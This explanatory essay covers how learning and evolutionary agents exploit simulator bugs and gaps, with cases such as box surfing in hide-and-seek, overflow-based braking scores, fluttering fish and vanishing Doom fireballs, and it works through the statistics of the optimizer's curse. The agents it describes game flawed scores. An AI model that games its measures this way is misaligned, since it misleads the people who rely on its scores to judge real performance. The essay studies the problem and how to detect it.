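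Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building. Baker and colleagues believed this would be the last development, but after 380 million games the seekers began to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The team called this box surfing. Baker told Inverse that this strategy probably surprised them most.

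A person can't ride a box like this, because anyone who stands on a box and pulls steadily at it also pushes back on it just as hard with their feet, so the box stays still. The simulated players moved by applying a force to themselves, without needing anything to push against. This was a harmless substitute for walking while a player was on the floor, but a player on top of a box could grip it and use the same force to move both itself and the box.

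Surfing was hard to detect in the statistics that Baker and colleagues used to track progress, because box movement increased only slightly when it began. They left the force unchanged and reported surfing as the fifth of six strategies. In the sixth, the hiders responded by locking every box before building a shelter. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25 and 36 percent more boxes, respectively, than a single hider, but the hiders' reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time.

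Baker and colleagues count surfing as a strategy, but they also list it among the unwanted behaviors they would like future environments to prevent. For anyone training a physical robot to move boxes, surfing would be a simulation artifact, and the force that moves an agent with nothing to push against would be a simulator defect.

The players also found faults in how the simulator handled contact. The hiders could permanently remove a ramp by pushing it into a corner of the arena at the right angle, which sent it out through the wall, according to the team's blog post, which Dharna and colleagues quote. Tech Monitor reports that the seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

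MuJoCo's soft contacts may explain how the hiders pushed ramps through the walls. Bodies that press together can sink into each other a little. A ramp wedged into a corner presses on two walls at once, and a hard enough push could drive it so deep that the engine ejects it on the wrong side. This would fit the team's description. The ramps probably didn't tunnel, because tunneling requires a high speed and the hiders were pushing them. The published accounts don't trace the fault to a particular calculation or report a repair.

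### A force too large to store

Errors can also come from how a computer stores numbers. An unsigned 16-bit integer holds values from 0 to 65,535. Larger values wrap around, so 65,536 is stored as 0 and 65,546 as 10. A program that checks for dangerously high forces can therefore read an enormous force as a tiny one and accept it.

Robert Feldt encountered this problem in 1997, when he used evolution to design software for stopping aircraft on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable wound on two drums, and the software controls their braking pressure. Feldt wanted it to stop the plane quickly and smoothly, with little stress on the plane, the hook, the cable and the pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

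Feldt found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, so he turned to the simulator. The evolved software was applying a braking force so large that the calculation of the force on the hook overflowed and sometimes gave zero. The simulator treated this as no stress and gave a perfect score, although the same commands would have been about the worst possible on a real carrier.

Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but in standard floating-point arithmetic a number that is too large becomes infinity. Rolling over to zero is typical of integers, so the program may have converted the force to an integer. Either way, integration errors grow gradually as motion gets faster, whereas here the score may jump from terrible to perfect when the braking force passes the limit. An engineer who checked the simulator at realistic forces would find nothing wrong. The experience led to proposals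 for deliberately using evolutionary search to find software bugs and to refine engineers' understanding of their requirements.

### How much the cases can establish

These accounts run from 1994 to 2026. They involve evolution and reinforcement learning, simulators written for a single project and a widely used engine, and errors in integration, contact and number storage. Better engines and different search methods have not eliminated such exploits. Many of the accounts are first-hand. Lehman and colleagues made everyone who submitted a selected story a co-author, so Sims, Cheney and Feldt helped describe their own cases. Dharna and colleagues present 26 cases, of which 16 are new accounts from the scientists involved, and they asked the original researchers for details about some of the others.

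These anecdotes don't show how often simulator exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes that they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody knows whether the 90 came from a few hundred projects or many thousands, because researchers whose searches produced ordinary walking robots had no story to send. Dharna and colleagues also looked for surprising behavior, so their collection can't give a rate either. The anecdotes also can't show whether contact errors cause more exploits than integration errors do, since a robot that flies is more likely to be reported than one that gains a little speed.

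The more general remarks are weak evidence of how common these exploits are. OpenAI, which ran the hide-and-seek experiment, writes that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or a physics engine in unintended ways, but this is an experienced team's impression and no count supports it. The supervisor at the University of Tsukuba calls such cases very common but cites Lehman and colleagues' collection as evidence. Dharna and colleagues describe their collection as a sequel to that one, and Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both, so agreement between the two is weaker support than it seems.

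The collections may also attribute too much to simulator errors. Dharna and colleagues include a simulated humanoid among their cases of programs exploiting bugs in a physics engine. The team that trained it wanted to find as many different gaits as possible and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The task usually ends a trial when the torso drops too low, but the team removed that rule to see what would happen. It had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground all the time. The humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air while its feet hardly touched the floor.

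A person can also move along the floor on their hips, so the humanoid's posture alone doesn't show a physics engine error. The humanoid may have glided more easily than a real body would, in which case the contact model was partly responsible. But the team had also removed a limit on the robot's behavior, and the team's measure of foot contact allowed it to move this way. Attributing the motion to the simulator would require comparing it with a physical robot's, or at least examining the contact forces.

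Collections of exploits include only those that someone noticed. Suppose a simulated walking robot covers 5.3 m in ten seconds, and 20 cm of that comes from energy its feet gain when the simulator pushes them out of the floor. Its gait and score look normal, so the engineer has no reason to investigate. To estimate how often searches exploit simulator errors, someone would have to run a fixed number of searches, check every outcome, including those that look normal, and publish all the results.

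## Exploits of missing or learned physics

An engineer who suspects an integration error can shorten the time step and rerun the simulation. If the walking robot still slides, the engine may be solving its equations correctly, but the equations may leave out relevant physics. Suppose the robot shakes a foot 1 cm to either side, 20 times a second. The foot's peak acceleration is (2π · 20)² · 0.01, or about 158 m/s², sixteen times the acceleration of gravity. A real motor needs a lot of torque for this, responds late, heats up and wears its gears. If the simulated motor reaches every commanded angle instantly, with no penalty for torque, heat or wear, nothing steers the search toward a slower gait.

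### Jittering feet on the Open Ant

Lupu and colleagues saw this in early experiments with the Open Ant, the small four-legged robot whose simulator misranked its policies. Some policies earned a high simulated reward by jittering the feet rapidly with bang-bang control, which flips each command between its extremes. The physical robot could not reproduce the behavior.

The Open Ant's reward has no penalty for large actions, unlike the simulated benchmark that inspired the robot, and adding one might have discouraged the jitter. Lupu and colleagues fixed the simulator instead. They sent high-frequency commands to the simulated motors, watched whether the robot crept across the floor, and adjusted the softness and damping of the contacts until it stopped sliding. They also found that the simulated motor controller applied large torques in response to small errors, so they gave the motor model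 a time constant of 0.12 s. If this acts as a simple lag, a leg keeps about 80 percent of its commanded amplitude when swinging once a second, but about 13 percent when shaking ten times a second.

The jitter therefore seems to have come from both the contact model and the motor model. The paper gives no scores for these early experiments and doesn't test the repairs separately, so it doesn't show how much each model contributed.

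The repaired simulator still leaves out motor heating and wear. On a cheaper version of the robot, the knee needs about 0.54 newton-meters of torque during walking. Its motor can reach 1.4 but has a nominal rating of 0.28. The simulator models the motor's stiffness, damping and maximum torque but not its temperature, so the simulated motor can carry this load indefinitely. When Lupu and colleagues stalled the real joints under a heavy weight, one of these motors overheated and shut down after about 30 minutes. Walking also wore holes in the robot's feet and raised dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction.

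### A robotic fish in water without a wake

Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a controller for a soft robotic fish with one motor, which bends the tail by pulling on two tendons. Their simulator calculates the water's force from the fish's velocity at that instant. It doesn't track how the water itself is moving, so the tail leaves no wake. The thrust depends on the tail's speed v, which depends on the stroke's amplitude A and frequency f:

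v = 2πfA

thrust ∝ v²

A 20° stroke once a second and a 2° flutter ten times a second have the same peak speed, so the model computes the same thrust for both. A real fish gets its thrust from the vortices it sheds with large strokes. When the policy could set the motor's angle directly, training converged on the small, fast flutter.

The simulated motor made fluttering easy too. It was almost massless, had no delay and followed its commands nearly perfectly. After the pool trials, the team measured the real motor and found that its rotor had about 11 times the simulated inertia and its position control was about 150 times weaker. With those values, the real motor would have to be at least 16° away from its target to produce enough torque for a 2° flutter at ten beats a second, compared with about 0.01° for the simulated motor.

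Plots of the unrestricted direct policy show it commanding a rapid oscillation that the motor doesn't reproduce. This comparison comes from simulation, since Maloney and colleagues never ran the policy on the fish. They expected the oscillation to fail in real water. It may well be a simulation artifact, but nobody has shown that it is, and they say their experiments can't settle the question. They had no measurements outside the range of 1 to 4 beats a second to check the fluid model against.

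Two simple restrictions didn't remove it. With a limit on the motor's speed, the policy reduced the amplitude and raised the frequency, which kept the speed the same. The team also tried a filter that smooths the commands. A filter with time constant T reduces the amplitude of fast commands, but the speed that remains is

v = 2πfA / √(1 + (2πfT)²)

This rises with frequency and levels off at A/T. The policy therefore still gains speed, and simulated thrust, by commanding a faster oscillation.

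To address this, the team stopped letting the policy set the motor's angle directly. Instead, the policy sets the frequency, center and four shape coefficients of a rhythmic stroke. A cap on the frequency keeps the stroke within the range where the team had fitted the fluid model. In simulation, 97 percent of the tail's velocity power (a measure of how its motion divides among frequencies) was below 4 Hz with this method, compared with 44 percent under direct control. The policies had trained with different fluid and motor models, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference.

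The restricted policy swam in an outdoor pool without further training, despite the inaccurate motor model and a mistake that set the frequency cap to 6 Hz instead of 4. It came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 stationary targets and within 20 cm of 13. The trials show that a crude simulator can be good enough for a restricted controller. But the cap would also keep someone testing a specification from finding any real loophole that needs a faster stroke.

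### Simulators learned from recordings

Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as a simulator. They record the states of a system in operation and the commands it receives, then train the network on these records to predict the next state from recent states and commands. To simulate a longer run, they feed each prediction back into the network as input.

Training corrects the network only where there are examples. If no recorded robot ever leaned over by 40°, the network still predicts what a robot leaning that far will do next, but no example has corrected that prediction, and it may make the task harder or easier than it really is. A policy trained to improve its simulated score will tend to move toward states where the errors make the task easier, so the errors that matter most to the final policy usually favor it.

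*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example from a scenario in the video game *Doom*. Monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the player's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned from these recordings to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then trained a small controller entirely inside the game simulated by these networks.

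In some runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball started to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear. The specification rewarded survival, which the player was meant to achieve by dodging. In the real game, a player's movement can't make a fireball disappear, so this was a simulation artifact. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller also received the network's internal state, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory.

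They made the exploit harder by adding randomness. The network predicts several possible futures with different probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often the simulator picks an unlikely one. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
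| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores did slightly worse in the real game than a player that moved at random, which scored 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator almost always chose the most likely future, in which no fireball formed, so the monsters never fired whatever the player did. At higher temperatures, the fireballs returned and moved less predictably, which made it harder for the controller to use the network's errors to control them. At 1.30, the simulated game was so difficult that the controller learned less from it.

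Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing in the real game. They could not have found it from scores in the learned game, which fell steadily as the temperature rose. At the best temperature, the average score in the real game was 1,092 steps, but results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556.

### A recording without a fall

The same problem appears in the Robotic World Model, a recent simulator for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The simulator is a published neural network that predicts the robot's motion, and *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined it. The network's creators had released a trained version and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking, with 10,000 rows of body motion, joint angles, speeds and torques. Singh rebuilt the network and trained new versions on most of the recording.

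The rebuilt simulators were accurate on parts of the recording that Singh had held back. Singh then trained policies in three of them and ran each policy for 80 episodes in a MuJoCo model that Singh had built by hand. The paper calls this model "physics", but nothing in the audit ran on a robot. All three policies fell in every episode, whereas in the learned simulators they had fallen in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes, or about one.

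To check that walking was possible in the MuJoCo model, Singh ran a walking policy from the network's creators, which fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. In a first test, a new policy trained in the released network fell in 10 percent of episodes. It had earned a simulated reward of 2.07, while the three policies that always fell had earned between 3.79 and 5.13, so choosing by simulated reward would have favored those three.

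Singh attributes much of the failure to the recording, in which the robot never falls. A separate part of the learned simulator predicts when an episode should end, and it had no falls to learn from. Even when Singh gave it the true motion leading up to a fall, it predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in no more than 12 percent of cases. A policy could therefore get into a position that would topple a real robot and keep collecting reward.

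The released network also missed all eight falls in the same kind of check and still produced a policy that mostly walked, so missing falls can't be the whole explanation. The failed policies also strayed further from the recorded motion. Their states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recording as those of the creators' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released network. The recording also covered few walking speeds and turning rates, and only 12.8 percent of the speeds and turning rates that the policies had to practice were close to a recorded one.

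Singh tried to fill the gap with 6 million steps from the MuJoCo model, including random motion and runs by policies that often fell. Policies trained in the resulting simulator still didn't walk. This simulator made five predictions instead of one and subtracted a penalty from the reward when they disagreed, which should keep a policy close to familiar states. The penalty outweighed the reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each simulated episode after one step. Singh later found two mistakes in these simulators' setup, so the attempt is a poor test of whether examples of falls would have helped. The audit is also one person's work on one robot and one gait, and no independent group has repeated it.

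### Video models and vanishing objects

Some researchers now test robot policies inside models that generate video. The model generates the next camera images from the current ones and the policy's commands. The policy responds to the new images, and the loop repeats. With these video world models, researchers don't have to build a virtual kitchen or measure the friction of a cup, but the models have no explicit rule that a cup must continue to exist.

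*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras and checked the model's predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. On ordinary tasks, the model ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded. The team also used the model for adversarial testing, editing hazards into the starting images and looking for unsafe behavior. The team reproduced some of the unsafe behaviors with real robots, so at least those were not simulation artifacts.

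Other generated videos contain events that no robot could cause. Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *RoboProbe*, had two people label 761 videos of robots handling objects. Three of the five generators were world models made for robots or other physical machines, and the other two were general video generators. The percentages are the shares of each model's videos with the fault:

| Fault | Three physical world models | Two general generators |
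|---|---|---|
| An object appears from nowhere, duplicates or vanishes | 12.6 to 15.9% | 30.4% and 56.2% |
| An object moves before anything touches it | 19.7 to 43.2% | 44.8% and 80.5% |
| An object passes through a solid surface | 10.5 to 14.6% | 21.6% and 53.1% |

These videos were generated from written prompts, and no policy chose actions in response to the images. The figures show how often the faults occur without a search for them, but not how often a policy would benefit from them. Yang and colleagues also built software to detect the faults. It wrongly flagged 12.3 percent of real recordings as showing objects that appeared, duplicated or vanished, so a tester who relied on it would discard some valid results.

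The faults tend to occur when the robot touches something. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that scenes are usually stable before contact, but an object may disintegrate or deform unrealistically once the robot starts to handle it. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) reports that its model reproduced arm movements closely but had difficulty with objects, though it still ranked the policies correctly.

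A simulator that ranks policies correctly may still be unsuitable for testing a specification. Suppose a robot has to clear a table, and the formula requires that no cup be on the table after 60 seconds. If cups in the simulator can vanish when bumped, a policy can satisfy the formula by bumping them, much as the *Doom* controller survived by putting out fireballs. The ranking may still be right if this happens equally often with every policy, but a search for ways to satisfy the formula could settle on bumping cups.

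Recent studies disagree on whether video models make policies look better or worse than they are. The Gemini Robotics Team's model underestimated success. *ProWorld* (2026) warns that invented interactions can inflate success rates and hide real failures, and *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes an optimistic bias when failure depends on contact. A model could make both errors, showing some successful attempts as failures and some failed attempts as successes. A search would benefit from the false successes even if the model underestimated success on average.

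A world model can also estimate a policy's success rate accurately but show the wrong kind of failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should put a cloth in a basket. In the reference run, the robot grasped the cloth and dropped it, while in the generated video it tried to grasp the basket. Both runs count as failures, but an engineer would fix different things after watching them. The paper compares seven world models with RoboTwin, a conventional robot simulator. The models' estimates of how often policies made planning and execution errors were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average.

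They also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving an object slightly, that made a policy's success rate drop in RoboTwin. In 95.2 percent of cases, the world models showed too small a change in the success rate. A tester using one of these models could conclude that the object's position hardly matters. Since RoboTwin is itself a simulator, these results measure disagreement with a physics engine, and some of the differences could come from errors in RoboTwin.

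One remedy is to add the kind of example the ANYmal recording lacked. *ProWorld* trains its video model on failed interactions as well as successful ones, including missed grasps that leave the object where it was. This reduced the number of invented successes in the developers' own tests. However, the failed interactions came from a conventional simulator, so the video model may also learn that simulator's contact errors.

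*HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a second network to estimate how unreliable each eight-frame piece of generated video is, because prediction errors build up over a long run and can mislead a policy trained on the video. The second network learns by comparing generated videos with real recordings of the same actions, including failed attempts. It could alert a tester to video in which a cup dissolves on contact, but it may be less reliable for actions unlike any in the recordings, and a search is likely to try such actions.

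## Why stronger search finds more simulator errors

A search program has no instructions to look for simulator errors. It keeps the behaviors with the highest simulated scores, and each of those scores has two parts:

simulated score = real score + simulator error

The sliding robot and the robot that knocks over a table both score 0.11 in simulation. If a real robot shook its feet the same way as the sliding robot and stayed where it was, its robustness would be −5, so the simulator's error would be 5.11. If the other robot knocked over a slightly heavier table in the building and scored 0.05, the error would be only 0.06. The search ranks behaviors by their simulated score, which combines real robustness with simulator error, so selecting for a high score selects partly for error.

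### How much of the winning score is error

Search can select for simulator errors even when those errors average zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if you pick the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates will average about 0.85.

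Suppose a search tries 1,000 behaviors. Their real scores and the simulator's errors are independent of each other, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

1. Variances add, so the simulated scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.
2. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected simulated score is therefore 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.
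3. Real scores and errors vary equally, so on average they contribute equally to the winner's score. About 2.3 points are real and 2.3 are error.

The behavior the search picks is still much better than a typical one, but it usually isn't the best of the 1,000, which has a real score of about 3.2.

In general, the expected share of error in the winner's score is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the simulated scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) proves an equivalent result for language-model systems that keep whichever proposed change scores best. The paper identifies this as the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

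A larger search increases both the real part and the error in the winner's score. The error is about 1.8 points with 100 behaviors and about 3.1 with 100,000. The real part grows by the same amount, so in this example a stronger search still finds better behavior.

### A bug that one behavior in 10,000 touches

The same simulator might also have a rare bug that one behavior in 10,000 triggers, gaining 10 points whatever its real score. A search of 100 behaviors has about a 1 percent chance of finding a behavior that triggers the bug, while a search of 100,000 finds about ten on average.

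Those ten cases score 10 on average, and the lowest of them scores about 7.8 on average. The highest of the other 99,990 behaviors scores about 6.2 on average, so the ten cases usually fill the first ten places on the list.

| Behaviors tried | Chance of meeting the bug | Winner's average simulated score | Winner's average real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5.1 | 2.1 |
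| 10,000 | 63% | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 12.1 | 1.1 |

The simulated score keeps rising as the search grows, but the largest search returns a worse behavior than the smallest. Without the bug, the largest search would have returned a behavior with a real score of about 3.1.

These figures assume that the search draws behaviors at random. Most searches instead vary their best candidates, which makes the problem worse once they have found a bug. Suppose an evolutionary search keeps the better half of a population of 100 in each generation and copies every survivor once. If a behavior triggers the bug and its copies do too, their number doubles each generation, and they fill the population within seven generations.

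A search of this kind can also reach an error that random draws would almost never find. Sims's swimming creatures didn't need to start with an extreme twitch, because each slightly faster twitch would have given them a little more free energy from the integrator.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) supports this distinction for language models. It shows that, for a broad class of score distributions, the expected best score of n random draws grows no faster than a power of log n. Going from 100 draws to 100,000 multiplies log n by only 2.5. The paper concludes that picking the best of n draws avoids the most severe failures that can occur when training shifts a model toward high-scoring outputs.

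### Simulation optimization bias

Robotics researchers have formalized the selection argument. In *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018) call the effect simulation optimization bias and warn that policy search on a "slightly faulty simulator" can easily maximize this bias.

Their version uses a family of simulators that differ in settings such as mass, friction and motor delay. Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over the whole family. The search can't run every simulator, so it draws n of them at random and picks the policy with the highest average score on those, written Ĵₙ(θ). The bias is

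E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max J(θ)

where both maximums run over all policies. The first term is the score that the search should expect to report. The second is the best average that any policy achieves over the whole family.

The bias can't be negative. In every draw of n simulators, the search's winner scores at least as high as the policy that is best over the whole family, because the search picks the highest score. Over many draws, that policy's score averages max J(θ), so the winner's score averages at least that much. The bias is zero only if the policy that is best overall has the highest score in practically every draw.

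Suppose half the simulators have slippery floors and half have grippy ones. One gait scores 10 on slippery floors and 0 on grippy floors, another does the reverse, and a third scores 6 on both. The third gait is the best overall, with an average of 6. A search that uses one simulator always finds a gait that scores 10, so the bias is 4. With two simulators, the floors match half the time, and the winner averages 10. Otherwise the third gait wins with an average of 6. The expected winning score is therefore 8, and the bias falls to 2. With four simulators, the bias is 1.25.

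Adding simulators never increases the expected bias. A policy's average score over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of its average scores over the n + 1 subsets that leave one simulator out. On each subset, the policy that wins on the full set scores no higher than that subset's own winner, so its score on the full set can't be higher than the mean of the subsets' winning scores.

Muratore and colleagues can't calculate the bias directly, because that requires the true average over the whole family. Instead they estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap, which is how far a trained policy falls short of the best possible one. They train a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then draw fresh sets and train a reference policy on each. They average how much each reference outperforms the candidate on the reference's own set, and calculate an upper confidence bound. Training stops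 when the bound is low enough. Each reference has an advantage on the set it trained on, so the method tends to overestimate the gap, which makes it cautious.

A later review, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), describes the bias as a measure of transfer to a target drawn from the same distribution as the simulators. A real building may not come from that distribution. If every simulator in the family has the same collision bug, the bias can shrink to zero while the winning policy still exploits the bug.

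### Everyday errors and rare errors

The two worked examples have different consequences. A slightly wrong mass or friction coefficient changes most scores a little, so the search may pick the second-best or tenth-best gait, which still works. A rare large error can give the top score to a behavior that doesn't work at all.

The Open Ant's misranking looks like everyday error, because all the tested policies still walked. Most of the documented exploits, including Feldt's overflow and the flying robot, look more like the rare bug. The twitching swimmers and the fish's flutter are in between, since their errors become large only at high frequencies. These are selected anecdotes, so they don't show which kind of error is more common.

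Koos and others hypothesized in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena (cited in the review by Muratore and colleagues). To address this, they used a search that balances a behavior's score against how well it is likely to transfer to the real world.

Ordinary errors are harmless only under certain conditions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which studies reward functions for language models, shows that stronger selection keeps increasing real value if errors are independent of real value and large errors become rare quickly enough. It also gives a counterexample in which errors depend on real value. Real values have a standard deviation of 1. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 for options with a real value between −1 and 1, and all other options have no error. As selection gets stronger, the expected real value of the chosen options tends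 to zero, because the highest measured scores come from mediocre options with large positive errors.

Simulator errors may well depend on real performance in a similar way. A robot that shakes its feet fast enough to exploit the contact model isn't taking steps, so its real score is probably poor. In that case, the example in which the bug affects good and bad behaviors alike is too optimistic.

### Would a better simulator solve the problem?

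Improving the simulator works well against everyday errors. In the search of 1,000 behaviors, reducing the errors' standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the error in the winner's score from 2.3 points to 0.7. A standard deviation of 0.1 leaves about 0.03 points of error and raises the winner's real score to 3.2, almost the best available.

Rare errors can remain after the same improvement. The everyday errors contribute 1 to the mean squared error, and the bug contributes only 10² ÷ 10,000, or 0.01. An engineer who eliminated all the everyday errors would reduce the mean squared error by 99 percent, but a search of 100,000 behaviors would still put about ten cases of the bug at the top of its list. The engineer would need about 30,000 random tests to have a 95 percent chance of encountering the bug.

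If the bug were worth 3 points instead of 10 and the everyday errors stayed the same, a behavior that doesn't trigger it would usually score highest in the search of 100,000. Making the bug rarer helps only until the search grows. If one behavior in 100,000 triggered it, a search of a million would again include about ten that did.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a similar case for models that predict the effects of treatments. The model is trained on data from randomly assigned treatments and is accurate on average, but the treatment it recommends has a high predicted benefit and no real benefit. This happens because the choice of treatment selects a region of the data where the model is wrong.

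Singh found that prediction accuracy in the learned simulator for ANYmal D was a poor guide to whether the resulting policies could walk. Singh trained 18 copies of the released network a little further on data from the hand-built MuJoCo model. All 18 predicted that model's motion more accurately than the released network did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk in the MuJoCo model. Only 2 of the 18 were more accurate 100 steps ahead, so a longer test might have given some warning. Singh didn't show that exploitation caused each failure.

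According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a simulator can't practically replicate the real world exactly, and doesn't need to for a policy to transfer. This is reasonable for a given policy, because the simulator only has to be accurate for what that policy does. But a search keeps producing new policies, so the simulator has to be accurate for whatever any of them might do.

Engineers can restrict the search instead, as Maloney and colleagues did with the fish. Another method penalizes a policy for straying from one that already works on the real robot. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) finds that a strong penalty prevents useful improvement, a weak one lets the policy exploit the simulator's errors, and in many settings no strength avoids both problems. Like the cap on the fish's stroke, the penalty can also hide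 real loopholes.

### What a ranked list of findings contains

Suppose the specification is so defective that one behavior in 100 exploits a loophole that would also work in deployment and adds 2 points to its score. One in 10,000 triggers the 10-point simulator bug. All of these behaviors satisfy the formula in simulation but violate the intent, so a search of 100,000 behaviors returns about 1,000 specification defects and ten simulation artifacts.

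About 99 percent of the findings are specification defects, but artifacts take nearly all of the first ten places. An engineer who watches only those ten recordings could conclude that the simulator is broken and the formula is fine. Ten findings picked at random from the whole list would have only about a one in ten chance of including any artifact. Random sampling works only if the search has kept a varied list, because a search that copies its best results may return hundreds of versions of the same exploit.

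*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar in a search for aircraft wings. A neural network predicted each wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second, and a detailed airflow simulation then checked selected wings. One search method made 4,096 predictions and sent the 32 wings with the highest predicted scores to the detailed simulation. None of those wings produced a usable result at the lowest of three lift settings, while 26 and 37 percent did at the other two.

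Reordering the best predicted wings using the detailed results hardly helped. A method that also used the results to generate new wings raised the two higher figures to 77 percent, but reached only 4 percent at the lowest setting. The team also trained programs to predict which wings would fail, but some did worse than guessing on wings that the searches proposed.

This evidence applies to specification testing only by analogy. The wing searches had a fixed goal, and the detailed simulation is also a model. Many of the failures happened because the software couldn't divide the space around the wing into cells, which doesn't prove that the wing would fly badly.

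Ranking findings by margin also makes little sense for many task specifications, because a larger margin doesn't make a finding more serious. The walking robot's torso starts at 0.45 m, so no behavior can score above 0.15, even if the robot flies in the simulator. A smooth slide can come close to that limit, while a realistic gait loses points whenever the torso dips. The engineer can avoid favoring the slide by treating all positive scores alike.

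But a pass mark also selects for simulator error. Suppose a behavior's true score is 1 point below the pass mark, and the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The behavior passes in simulation only if the error is greater than 1 point, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The error in those cases averages about 1.53 points, according to a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If most of the behaviors that a search tries would really fail the specification, many of those that pass may do so only because of simulator error, wherever they rank.

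## What agreement between simulators shows

If the walking robot's slide depends on an error in one physics engine, it may disappear in an engine that calculates contact differently. Rerunning the test in a second simulator is therefore a natural check, but the comparison means little if results vary between identical runs in the first. Most published measurements of agreement, whether between simulators or between repeated runs in one simulator, come from tests of driving systems rather than specifications, so they apply to the slide only by analogy.

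### Repeating a test in the same simulator

A test is flaky if its result changes between runs even though neither the test nor the system has changed. In principle, a simulator can avoid this, because a program that starts from the same numbers and the same random seed should calculate the same trajectory every time.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin checked this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on a game engine. They ran 220 short scenarios ten times each. A neural network drove the car, and every scenario contained one hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. They counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any safety requirement differed between runs. By this measure, 96 of the 220 scenarios (43.6 percent) were flaky. The measure is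 strict, because a scenario counts as flaky even if the car fails every time but goes through one red light in some runs and two in others. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, but the driving program and the roads were also simpler.

The same researchers had reported less flakiness a year earlier. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found that 40 of 128 scenarios (31.3 percent) were flaky in CARLA and none of 200 were flaky in MetaDrive. The two studies used different scenarios, versions of CARLA and versions of the driving network, so the difference doesn't show that CARLA has become less repeatable.

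For the later study, the team also looked for the moment at which two runs of a scenario separate. They compared the sensor readings and the driving commands at every step. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, and 217 did so within the first three sensor readings, less than a fifth of a second into the run. Osikowicz and colleagues therefore attribute most of the variation to the way the simulator sets up a scenario. They suspect several underlying causes:

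- Tasks that run in parallel may finish in a different order each time.
- Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions.
- Some code may follow the computer's clock instead of the simulated time.
- Game engines favor fast graphics over exact repetition.

Small differences can then grow. In one motorway scenario, a neighboring car sometimes accelerated past the car under test and cut in, which caused a severe collision and ended the attempt. In other runs, the neighboring car cut in while still behind, the collision was milder, and the car under test finished the route.

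The study also gives a similarity score for pairs of runs, which fell below 10 percent after 12 seconds in CARLA. The low score exaggerates the difference between runs because it multiplies the similarities from every step, and 12 seconds contain 240 steps with two comparisons each. An average similarity of 99.5 percent over those 480 comparisons is enough to bring the product down to 10 percent. In 124 of the scenarios, the runs diverged but the violation counts never changed. A tester can work with a simulator like this as long as the differences don't affect the verdict.

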